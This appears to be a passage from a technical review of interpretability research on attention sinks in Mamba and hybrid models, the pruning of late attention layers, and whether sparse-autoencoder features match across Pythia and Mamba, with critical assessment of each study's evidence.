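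This argument doesn't need a softmax, but it makes several strong assumptions. Every layer has the same weights, although a second theorem allows weights that converge with depth. All channels share one gate and one decay rate. The matrix that compares tokens is symmetric, and the first token has a positive score with itself. The model has no short convolution, and the result describes the limit of infinite depth. A real Mamba model has finitely many layers with different weights, so the theorem suggests a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

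### The test on Falcon-Mamba-7B

Nguyen and colleagues looked for this tendency in Falcon-Mamba-7B. They reconstructed the recurrence's implicit weights with a formula that Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived for Mamba. With one decay rate per channel, the weight of token $j$ at a later token $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j} = (C_i \cdot B_j)\;\Delta_j\; e^{-a(\Delta_{j+1} + \dots + \Delta_i)}$$

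where $C_i$ is the vector that token $i$ uses to read the state. The three factors are how well the two tokens match, how strongly the layer wrote token $j$, and how much of it has survived.

The test used 170 texts of 16 tokens each and 200 randomly chosen channels out of the 4,096 in each layer. A channel counted as having a sink if the first token's average weight was above 0.3. The share of channels with a sink rose with depth. Averaged over layers, this share was higher for the first token than for any other position.

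The result supports a special role for the first token in later layers, but it is hard to compare with transformer results. In a softmax layer, a weight of 0.3 means 30% of the total. Mamba's reconstructed weights have no fixed total, so a channel can pass the threshold because all its weights are large. For their attention maps, Nguyen and colleagues also applied a softmax to the reconstructed weights, which makes them sum to 1, a constraint Mamba lacks. Longer texts would be a stronger test, because the first token's contribution has little time to fade over 16 tokens.

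The theorem also doesn't directly predict this result, because it describes where the token vectors end up, while a sink concerns the weights between them. If all the vectors became identical, every token would have the same match and the same step size, so the weights would differ only in how much each token had decayed. The first token would then have the smallest weight, because it would have decayed the longest. Something else must explain the large weights in Falcon-Mamba, or the model must be far from the limit the theorem describes.

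### Why the two Mamba measurements can disagree

Jiang and Zhang measured the factor $\Delta_j$, which is how wide the gate opens, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured the whole product. These two measurements can give opposite results on the same text.

Suppose a text consists of a start token, ten words, a line break and ten more words. The step size is 2 at both boundary tokens and 0.1 at every word, the decay rate is 1, and all tokens match equally well. The table shows what the last word reads from the state.

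| Token | Step size | Share that survives | Weight at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 2 | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| Line break | 2 | 37% | 0.74 |
| Last word | 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 |

The start token and the line break are equally strong state sinks by Jiang and Zhang's measure. But the start token has a smaller reconstructed weight than the last word, because the gate opened wide at the line break and erased most of the earlier state. A strong state sink at line breaks can therefore prevent a first-token sink. The papers also studied different models, so it would be useful to apply both measurements to one model.

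Both results are consistent with the softmax explanation of attention sinks. A wide gate or a large reconstructed weight doesn't show that Mamba uses a token to output nothing, and Mamba doesn't need such a token to do so.

### Spikes before softmax layers

Hybrids have some softmax layers, and these should still need sinks. The massive activations that help build sinks last through most of an ordinary transformer. In hybrids with few softmax layers, Su and colleagues found that the sink token's activations instead rise sharply just before each softmax layer and fall again afterwards.

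The measurements covered ten research models, with five recurrent designs at two sizes each. Each model had 24 layers, two of which were softmax layers. In each of 500 texts, the measurements tracked the activation of the token that received the most attention through the recurrent layers before each softmax layer. The activation peaked in the last of these recurrent layers in 99.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A layer picked at random would match the peak 9% of the time.

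Other tokens also peaked in the same place in 41% to 94% of cases, so the location of the peak is not enough to identify a sink. The peak's height distinguishes sinks much better. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the sink token's peak was typically 6.5 to 20 times its largest earlier value in the same group of recurrent layers, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 times for other tokens.

Su and colleagues also trained models with only one softmax layer, placed at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike moved with the softmax layer, though it was weak at layer 4. The models otherwise had the same design and training, so this is strong evidence that the position of the softmax layer determines where the spike forms.

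In one spike traced in detail, layer 11 wrote a large value into one coordinate of a token's vector. At layer 12, a softmax layer, the token attracted much of the attention, and an update with the opposite sign then cancelled most of the value. A transformer usually goes through this cycle only once, but a hybrid with few softmax layers repeats it for each of them, which makes sense if the large values mainly serve to create sinks.

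When softmax layers are closer together, the activations stay high between them and form plateaus. Su and colleagues measured the activation in the recurrent layers as a share of the smaller of the two neighbouring spikes. Across the five 1.3B designs, this share was 7% to 27% with two softmax layers, 27% to 60% with four, and 78% to 93% with eight. With softmax attention in every layer, the spikes and plateaus merge into the long stretch of massive activations seen in transformers.

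The pattern also appears, less clearly, in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with up to 397 billion parameters. The sink token's activation peaked just before the softmax layer in 75% to 100% of cases. The peak was about 3.3 times the largest earlier value in Kimi Linear's base model, but only 1.2 times in Nemotron-H 47B. In Nemotron-H 8B, the activation of one of the two ordinary comparison tokens peaked before softmax layers more often than the sink token's (84% compared with 75%). In all 12 models, however, the sink token had larger activations between softmax layers than either comparison token.

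### What the spikes do

The four coordinates whose deletion lowered average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6% are the ones where the first token spikes. Across six models, deleting them lowered accuracy by 5% on questions about everyday physics and by 88% on the hardest test of finding a hidden item. This difference fits the evidence that softmax layers do most of a hybrid's retrieval.

Deleting coordinates also causes normalisation to rescale the remaining ones. Su and colleagues tested this and several other explanations in two models with eight softmax layers. The table shows average accuracy (%) on four retrieval tasks.

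| Change to the first token before each softmax layer | 340M model | 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 47.1 |
| Delete four random other coordinates | 29.3 | 47.1 |
| Delete the four largest coordinates | 4.5 | 28.9 |
| Delete them but keep the original normalisation scale | 15.2 | 22.3 |
| Replace them with their average over the prompt | 21.9 | 21.9 |

Rescaling explains some of the damage in the smaller model and none in the larger one. The comparison with random coordinates is less informative than it looks, because those coordinates are far smaller. Su and colleagues searched for four other coordinates of similar combined size and found none, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of deleting these particular coordinates from that of any equally large change. Measuring where the heads attend after the deletion would also help. If the coordinates create the sink, deleting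 them should move attention away from the first token and cause the heads to add unwanted information.

Retrieval improved slightly when Su and colleagues did the opposite and kept the spikes large through the recurrent layers between softmax layers, without retraining. Average accuracy on the four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1% across the six models, and every model improved. In the two models where they ran controls, making the same edit to random coordinates or to another token had almost no effect. They suggest that the edit helps because it makes a hybrid's activations more like a transformer's, but this is mostly a description of the edit.

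### What remains after gating

Qiu and colleagues report that their models with output gates have no attention sink. When Su and colleagues added such gates to the softmax layers of 340-million-parameter hybrids, the spikes and plateaus became much smaller, but weak versions of both persisted throughout training. Removing the gates that Gated DeltaNet already has on its recurrent layers made the activations only moderately larger. Qwen3.5 has gates on its softmax layers and still shows both patterns.

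The disagreement is mostly about how weak a sink must be to count as absent. In Qiu's gated models, the first token still received 4.8% of the attention. If attention were spread evenly over a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would receive less than 1% on average, so some preference for it probably remains. *Softpick* (2025), which compares several alternatives to ordinary softmax attention, also reports weak sinks with gated attention, which reduced the sink rate from 48% to 5% and the largest activation from 6,453 to 136.

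Su and colleagues look for a peak at a particular layer, so even a small one counts. They also measure plateaus relative to the neighbouring spikes. In the hybrid with eight softmax layers, the plateau score rose from 91% to 99% when they added gates, although the activations became much smaller. Judged by that score alone, gating would appear to strengthen the plateaus.

Gates may leave weak sinks because a sigmoid gate never closes completely. A head whose gate is almost closed still adds a little of whatever it attends to, so training may still slightly favor attention to a token that has little effect on the output.

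Kimi K3 has gates on its softmax layers and limits activations in its feed-forward layers. Su and colleagues tested the activation limit by training two hybrids of about 390 million parameters, identical except for the limit. It squeezes two numbers to at most 4 and 25 in size before the layer multiplies them. The limit lowered the largest spike only from 261 to 241, and the spikes stayed in the same places. K3 could therefore still have spikes before its 24 softmax layers, though the gates probably keep them small. Its attention residuals make this less certain, because they let a layer give an earlier layer's output less weight, which makes it less necessary to cancel a large value with an opposite one.

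## What is lost when late-layer attention is removed

The developers of a hybrid model decide before training how few softmax layers it will have. Developers can also prune a trained transformer, deleting attention layers to save memory and time. A transformer can lose a quarter of its attention layers, mostly late ones, and score almost the same on common benchmarks. Circuits that include late heads may therefore matter less than they seem to, but benchmark accuracy may also not capture what those heads do.

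### Ranking layers by how little they change

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, ranked attention layers by comparing the residual stream before each one, $X$, with the residual stream after it, $Y$:

$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y)$$

A layer's importance score $S$ is zero if the layer leaves the direction of a token's vector unchanged. The score was averaged over sample texts, and the lowest-scoring layers were deleted all at once, without retraining. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) had already used the similarity between a layer's input and output to choose whole layers to remove.

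Suppose every token's vector has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. The cosine is 0.995, so $S$ is 0.005. Another layer might leave 99 out of 100 tokens unchanged and rotate the other by 60 degrees, which also gives an average $S$ of 0.005. The score therefore can't distinguish a layer that changes every token slightly from one that changes a few tokens substantially.

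Attention layers are generally redundant, and late ones usually score lowest for importance, but the first layer is a clear exception. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that removing the first attention layer of Llama 2 7B did up to 7.9 times as much damage as removing a later one. Similarly, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single whole layer except the first barely changed perplexity.

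### Attention layers and feed-forward layers

In tests by He and colleagues on the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the two halves of a transformer block responded differently to removal. They averaged scores over eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the best of four endings for a passage.

| Removed | Average accuracy (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 | 83.2 |
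| 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 82.3 |
| 12 attention layers | 67.3 | 80.2 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 53.4 | 33.6 |

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) quote almost the same figures: 0.703 for the whole model, 0.697 without eight attention layers and 0.534 without eight feed-forward layers. The second number differs slightly because they take the figures from the later journal version, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

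The comparison is uneven because feed-forward layers are much larger than attention layers. In Mistral, eight feed-forward layers hold about 1.4 billion parameters, while eight attention layers hold about 0.3 billion. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compares removals of equal numbers of parameters in Gemma 3 4B. Removing 12.5% of the parameters meant removing either four whole blocks or 23 of the 34 attention layers. Average accuracy was 58.9% without the four blocks and 33.1%, close to guessing, without the 23 attention layers. A model can do without many of its attention layers, but it still needs a substantial share of them.

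Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed the last third of the attention layers from Llama 2 7B. The model's average score fell only from 54.3 to 52.5, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 46.6 to 39.4. A higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, offset part of that loss in the average.

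### Three explanations for the redundancy

In *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) propose that late attention layers learn to suppress their own output during training. They measured the length of each attention layer's output relative to the length of the residual stream it is added to. In the 40-layer LLaMA-13B, this ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, and below 0.15 after layer 22, reaching 0.08 in the last layer.

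They also offer a way to find muted layers from the weights alone, called Gate-Norm. It multiplies a layer's query and key matrices and measures the size of the result:

$$m = \lVert W_q W_k^{\top} \rVert_F$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If $m$ is tiny, every attention score is close to zero and the layer attends almost evenly to all tokens. Saikumar and Varghese argue that such a layer adds nearly the same vector to every token, which carries little information. When they used $m$ to choose 13 attention layers to remove, LLaMA-13B's perplexity was 6.31, compared with 7.00 when they chose the layers by similarity. On Llama 2 13B, the two methods performed about equally well.

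Gate-Norm is clearly a useful pruning method, but the evidence that late attention layers learn to mute their own output is weaker. The residual stream tends to grow with depth because every layer adds to it. If attention outputs kept a length of 3 while the stream grew from 10 to 37.5, their relative length would fall from 0.3 to 0.08 without any muting. A more serious problem for the hypothesis is that He et al. (2026) found redundant attention layers even in randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing. Averaging may explain part of this. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only a tenth as long as each of them, so a layer that attends evenly writes a short vector even before training.

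Sok and colleagues instead attribute the redundancy to attention sinks, which let a head output almost nothing. They gave each head a sink score, which is its average attention to the start token, and removed heads one at a time from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed MMLU accuracy, while removing a low-scoring one sometimes lowered it. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in late layers.

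In early layers, sink scores were a less reliable guide to which heads were expendable. Gemma and Qwen had expendable early heads with low sink scores, and some early layers in Llama mattered despite high scores. Removing heads one at a time can also understate how much they matter together. Jiang and Zhang found that loss rose substantially when they removed Pythia's start-token heads as a group.

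The third explanation is that early layers have already gathered the context, so late layers mostly process the information already in each token's vector. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) takes its title from this idea. Liu and Liu (2025) make the related argument in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* that if the vectors of all tokens become nearly parallel in late layers, their keys become nearly identical, and a head can only average values that are already similar.

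### What separates the explanations

Attention maps provide one test of these three explanations. Late heads should attend evenly if query–key coupling is weak or token vectors are nearly parallel, whereas sink heads should concentrate their attention. In Gemma 3 4B, Sok and colleagues found even attention mainly in early layers, while late heads attended mostly to the start token or the current token. This favours the sink explanation over the versions of the other two that predict even attention. But it is a qualitative reading of one model's maps, and Saikumar and Varghese studied a different model.

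A sink also explains how a head's output stays small, but not why the head has little to add. Late heads could attend to sinks because earlier layers have already gathered the context. Their small outputs would then produce the low ratios that Saikumar and Varghese measured. The explanations are therefore partly compatible, and He and colleagues' 2026 paper combines sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and small attention outputs as causes.

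Models with an altered softmax would allow a better test of whether attention sinks contribute to the redundancy of late attention layers. A model with output gates can switch a head off without a sink. If its late attention layers can be removed with as little harm as those of an ordinary transformer, sinks are only a sign that a head is inactive. If removing them does more harm, the need for sinks probably causes some of the redundancy. Sok and colleagues say this has not been tested. The matched models that Qiu and colleagues trained with and without gates would suit the experiment well.

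Researchers can test whether earlier layers have already gathered the context by using tasks that require new information late in the network. Multiple-choice benchmarks are poorly suited to this because the model reads a short question and only has to rank a few answers, which is less demanding than producing a longer output.

### Tasks on which late attention matters

Liu and Liu removed the query and key matrices from the top eight of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, so tokens in those layers could no longer receive information from other tokens. They kept the value and output matrices, which still processed each token's own vector. They also rescaled each layer's output to limit the disruption. The table shows the results in per cent.

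| Task | Full model | Top 8 layers without query–key attention |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 70.6 | 61.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.7 | 36.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 62.9 | 34.5 |

This is a large loss from removing a quarter of the attention, and it counts against the idea that late layers have nothing left to gather. Performance drops more on mathematics and reasoning tasks than on factual recall, as we would expect if late heads fetch intermediate results. But the larger drop could also come from small errors adding up over long answers. If each token has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 100-token answer fails 63% of the time. To separate the two effects, we could score the damaged model on each token of a correct solution, given the correct tokens before it, so that its own mistakes couldn't accumulate.

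Sok and colleagues saw a similar gap when they removed the heads with the highest sink scores. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3 4B's average on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.9% to 64.3%, but its score on GSM8K fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Heads that contribute little to one kind of task can therefore be important for another.

Embedding models are a different kind of counterexample. They turn a text into one vector so that a search system can compare a question with many documents. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) removed layers from E5-Mistral, an embedding model based on Mistral 7B. They measured retrieval with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

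| Layers removed | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 57.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 24.7 |

Losing late attention seems to hurt an embedding model more than a model that predicts the next word, because the embedding model has to collect the meaning of the entire text in a single vector, while the other can often rely on nearby words. The embedding model's collapse without 16 attention layers is weaker evidence of this difference, since removing that many also lowers ordinary Mistral 7B's score on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ from 83.6% to 50.1% in Tropeano and colleagues' tests. The result at eight layers is better evidence, because ordinary Mistral loses almost nothing there.

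Lei and colleagues also pruned Mistral before training it for retrieval. This time, removing 16 attention layers lowered the score only from 56.1 to 53.7. So although E5-Mistral had learned to depend on its late attention layers, a model can learn to embed text without them if they are removed before retrieval training.

### How the test changes the verdict

A layer can look redundant by one test and important by another. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests on whole transformer layers, each containing both attention and a feed-forward network. *Replacement* overwrites one layer's weights with another's, so the overwritten layer's computation is lost. *Interchange* swaps the two layers, so both still run but in the opposite order. For each test, Garcia measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they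 don't change.

Two layers can pass the interchange test even if neither can replace the other. If one adds information about names and the other about dates, swapping their order may hardly matter, but removing either layer would matter.

On Qwen3 8B, using interchange to select which layers to delete was several times safer than using replacement. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods did equally well. A third method, which compares the layers' activations, was also worse than interchange on Qwen3. Deleting the layer selected by this third method, layer 7, raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting the one selected by interchange, layer 17, raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% for the third method and 10.2% for interchange.

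Garcia did not test attention layers separately, but the warning probably applies to them too. Even the figures for feed-forward layers vary with the method. Tropeano and colleagues quote a 2024 study by Siddiqui and colleagues in which removing four feed-forward layers cut Mistral's MMLU accuracy from over 60% to under 30%. In He and colleagues' 2024 paper, accuracy stayed at 61.7% after the same number were removed. Describing a layer as "redundant" is therefore incomplete without the selection method and the task.

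### Explanations and confidence after pruning

Tropeano and colleagues asked whether a pruned model that keeps its accuracy still reaches its answers in the same way. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B on eight datasets: three of multiple-choice science questions, three for classifying text as positive or negative, and two for judging whether a statement or answer follows from a passage. They ranked attention layers using the score from He and colleagues and removed up to 16, one at a time.

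Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. Removing 12 lowered it by less than 13 points for Mistral and the Llama models, but by up to 22 for Qwen3 4B.

To explain each answer, they used LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both methods hide different parts of the input, watch how the model's confidence changes, and give each token a score for its influence. An explanation is *faithful* if the tokens it ranks highest really are the ones the model depends on. Two measures test this by removing tokens:

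- *Comprehensiveness* is the average fall in confidence when the top-ranked tokens are removed. Higher is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the average fall when only the top-ranked tokens remain. Lower is better.

For example, suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. If its confidence falls to 40% without the top-ranked words, the drop contributes 0.5 to comprehensiveness. If the model is 80% confident with only those words, the difference contributes 0.1 to sufficiency. Tropeano and colleagues averaged over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, with 200 examples per dataset and three random seeds. The table shows some of the results with LIME.

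| Model and dataset | Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ARC Easy | 0 | 0.809 | 0.266 | 0.155 |
| | 8 | 0.798 | 0.280 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2 7B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| | 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3 4B, TweetEval | 0 | 0.650 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| | 8 | 0.644 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3 8B, BoolQ | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
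| | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |

Accuracy hardly changes in any of these cases, but comprehensiveness falls by more than half in three of them. Tropeano and colleagues find that faithfulness falls in 67 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. It falls in all 16 for Mistral and for each Qwen model, but in only 8 of 16 for Llama 3.

Some of this may reflect lower confidence, as they acknowledge. If removing the top words halves a model's confidence from 90% to 45%, the difference is 0.45. If a pruned model starts at 60% and also falls by half, the difference is only 0.30, although the words matter as much in proportion. Lower confidence would reduce both measures, and both fall in the Llama 2 and Qwen3 rows. Dividing each fall by the model's initial confidence would be a simple check.

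With one layer removed from Llama 3, the two measures move in opposite directions, each for the worse, which lower confidence can't explain. But the near-complete recovery after three more layers are removed is strange. It could be a real interaction between layers or a problem with that measurement, so it needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

After pruning, an explanation might look as reasonable to people as before, even though the model depends less on the words it highlights. Four annotators marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts, and the overlap between their choices and the explanations stayed fairly stable under pruning.

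### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Tropeano and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{l=1}^{10} \frac{n_l}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{accuracy}_l - \mathrm{confidence}_l \rvert$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of answers in group $l$ and $n$ is the total. If a group contains half of all answers, and its average confidence is 90% but only 70% of its answers are right, it adds 0.10 to the error.

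Calibration worsened in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. In 30 of the 40, it fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. These fluctuations occurred in all 15 sentiment combinations but in only five of the 15 with multiple-choice science questions. The sentiment labels are one or two tokens long, so a small disturbance to one token's score can greatly change the measured confidence.

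The Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment tasks, but this isn't necessarily an improvement, because a model can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that guesses between two equally common answers with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time.

The study used one prompt format per task, and some of the models were weak even before pruning. Llama 2, for instance, scored 49% on the two-way sentiment dataset SST-2 both before and after pruning, so explanations of its predictions there are little more than explanations of guesses. Still, the results across five models are good evidence that accuracy can stay stable while the relationship between input and confidence changes.

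### Circuits that include late heads

LIME and Kernel SHAP treat the model as a black box, so Tropeano and colleagues' results don't show what happened to any circuit. A circuit that includes a head in a deleted layer loses that head. The behaviour can still survive if another head takes over its role, though the algorithm may differ.

Measuring accuracy after removing late attention layers can understate their importance. Zeng and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-9B, two later softmax layers take over when the main retrieval layer fails. Deleting those two layers from the intact model would probably leave accuracy unchanged, because the main layer would still work. A pruning study would then make them look redundant, even though they let the model withstand damage elsewhere. In Nemotron-H, by contrast, the last attention layer does most of the lookup. Hybrids have few softmax layers, so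 evidence that late attention is expendable in ordinary transformers shouldn't be applied to them.

Pruning layers by their ranking score $S$ can also remove heads that a circuit needs. Researchers usually find a circuit on a narrow set of prompts, while pruning methods average $S$ over general text. A layer with a very low score can therefore contain a head that is essential to its circuit but acts on only one token in a hundred. The surviving heads may also behave differently, because every layer after a deleted one receives a different residual stream.

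For these reasons, a circuit found in the full model is only a hypothesis about the pruned one. A direct test would start with a circuit that includes late heads, delete attention layers in order of their scores, and repeat the activation patching after each deletion. If the effect moves to an earlier head that carries the same information, a different component is now carrying out the same algorithm. If accuracy holds but patching no longer finds that information anywhere, the model is probably solving the task another way.

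Training a language model from the start without late attention would instead show whether a model needs those layers to learn the circuit at all. Lei and colleagues' retrieval models come close, but they had already been pretrained with every attention layer in place.

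## Whether different architectures learn the same features

Interpretability researchers study features as well as circuits. A feature is a property of the text that a model represents in its activations, such as "this word names a city" or "this line is computer code". A monitor that looks for a concept depends more on features than on any particular attention head. If Mamba and a transformer learn the same features, much of what researchers know about one model's concepts could apply to the other, even where their circuits differ.

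### Comparing models without matching parts

Neuron 300 in one model has no special relation to neuron 300 in another, and Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's feed-forward neurons. Wang and colleagues, who also traced induction in Mamba, therefore compared the models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

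$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i(x)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ but penalises large activations, so only a few features are active at a time. In this study, $x$ had 768 entries and each dictionary had 24,576 features.

Researchers can compare features across two models by running both on the same text and seeing when each model's features activate. They can't compare the feature directions directly, because each model has its own residual stream.

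Wang and colleagues trained one SAE on the output of each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers and each of Mamba-130M's 24 layers. Pythia is a transformer, and both models learned from the Pile and split text into the same tokens. The researchers ran both models on a million tokens and gave each Pythia feature $i$ a score, which is its correlation with the best-matching Mamba feature $j$ in any layer:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(u_i - \bar{u}_i)(v_j - \bar{v}_j)\right]}{\sigma_{u_i}\,\sigma_{v_j}}$$

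Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the two features' activations at each token, $\bar{u}_i$ and $\bar{v}_j$ are their averages, and the $\sigma$ terms are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the two activations rise and fall exactly together. With about 590,000 Mamba features to choose from, some will correlate with any given Pythia feature by chance. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random SAEs of the same size and sparsity and got an average score below 0.2.

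### What a correlation of 0.74 means

On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the average score between Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. The table shows why this does not mean that about a quarter of what the features encode differs between the architectures. It also gives the average score between two separately trained Pythia models, and between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model from different random starting points.

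| Setup | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs, one Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama, another text collection | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

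The last column is a practical ceiling. The language model is the same there, but the score on OpenWebText is only 0.81 because SAE training is partly random. Training a second Pythia lowers the score by 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.02. On SlimPajama, which the published paper uses for its main result, the drops are 0.081 and 0.044. On both datasets, training a second model with the same architecture accounts for most of the drop from the ceiling.

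The ceiling can be much lower than this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A comparison of Llama with another architecture could therefore find that most features have no match even if the two models represented the same things. The paper also found that top-k SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, vary more between runs than SAEs with a penalty on activation. Top-k SAEs also have the lowest ceiling in the table.

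The 2.8-billion-parameter models are an exception to this pattern. Changing the architecture lowers the score by 0.055, while switching to another Pythia model lowers it by 0.031. The gap may mean that the architectures differ more at larger sizes. It may also arise because the second Pythia model was an earlier release of the first, and so may resemble it more closely than a new training run would.

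The difference in averages is also spread unevenly across features. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the second Pythia. Most of the loss therefore comes from a minority of features, some of which scored more than 0.2 lower in Mamba.

Individual neurons matched far less well than SAE features. Their average score was 0.291, compared with 0.078 by chance. Fewer than 15% of neurons scored above 0.4, while over 55% of SAE features scored above 0.7. Someone who compared only neurons would wrongly conclude that the two models have little in common.

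### Depth and complexity

Matching features in Pythia and Mamba tend to appear at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers most often matches one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The main exception is near the start, where Mamba's first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three. Wang and colleagues infer that Mamba uses a larger share of its layers for simple features than Pythia does. They found broadly similar results, with slightly lower scores, when they replaced Mamba with RWKV, another recurrent design.

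The best matches are mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, and these can score close to 1. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex tended to have lower match scores, both between architectures and between the two Pythia models. For example, one Pythia feature responded to kinds of intellectual works, such as treatises and hymns, while its closest match in Mamba responded to long words related to books, videos and events.

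A complex feature can score low even when the other model has the same concept. Suppose two features are active on the same two tokens out of 100, the first with strengths 4 and 1 and the second with strengths 1 and 4. Their correlation is only 0.46. Wang and colleagues could not separate such cases from real differences, so they did not identify any feature that only one architecture had. Most features that scored below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

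High scores for single-token features also need careful interpretation, because even an untrained model can have such features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. The resulting features often scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. However, they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike features from trained models, did not become more complex in later layers.

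If a Pythia feature and a Mamba feature both respond to an opening bracket, the match may show only that both models received the bracket as input. The random SAEs that Wang and colleagues used as a control don't rule this out, because they don't process text. A better control would match trained Pythia's features with those of a Mamba model with random weights. The interesting features would be those that match only after Mamba is trained.

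### A match rate of 99.98%

A study from September 2026 reports much stronger agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ignored the strength of each activation and recorded only whether a feature was active. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which two features are active, their Jaccard similarity is

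$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Of Mamba's 12,288 features, 12,285 (99.98%) were "aligned", meaning that $J$ between the feature and its most similar Pythia feature was above 0.35.

The threshold is low enough that "aligned" features can differ on almost half of their tokens. If two features are each active on 100 tokens and share 52 of them, their similarity is 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure how similar unrelated features would be by chance. Chance similarity depends on how often features activate. For example, two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens have a similarity of 0.33.

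The scores also fall in a suspiciously narrow range, from 0.234 to 0.412. Wang and colleagues found that over a quarter of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Simple features like these should have a Jaccard similarity close to 1, but no pair in the newer study scored above 0.412. One possible cause is that the researchers counted every activation above zero, so background noise could have lowered all the scores. Until someone explains the narrow range, the 99.98% figure adds little to the earlier evidence.

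The three exceptions all involve document structure or formatting:

- One Mamba feature responds to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles.
- Another responds to the separators in web addresses and has the lowest similarity of all.
- The third responds to a mixture of things, including slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish text. Its closest Pythia feature responds only to the line break after a time in a table.

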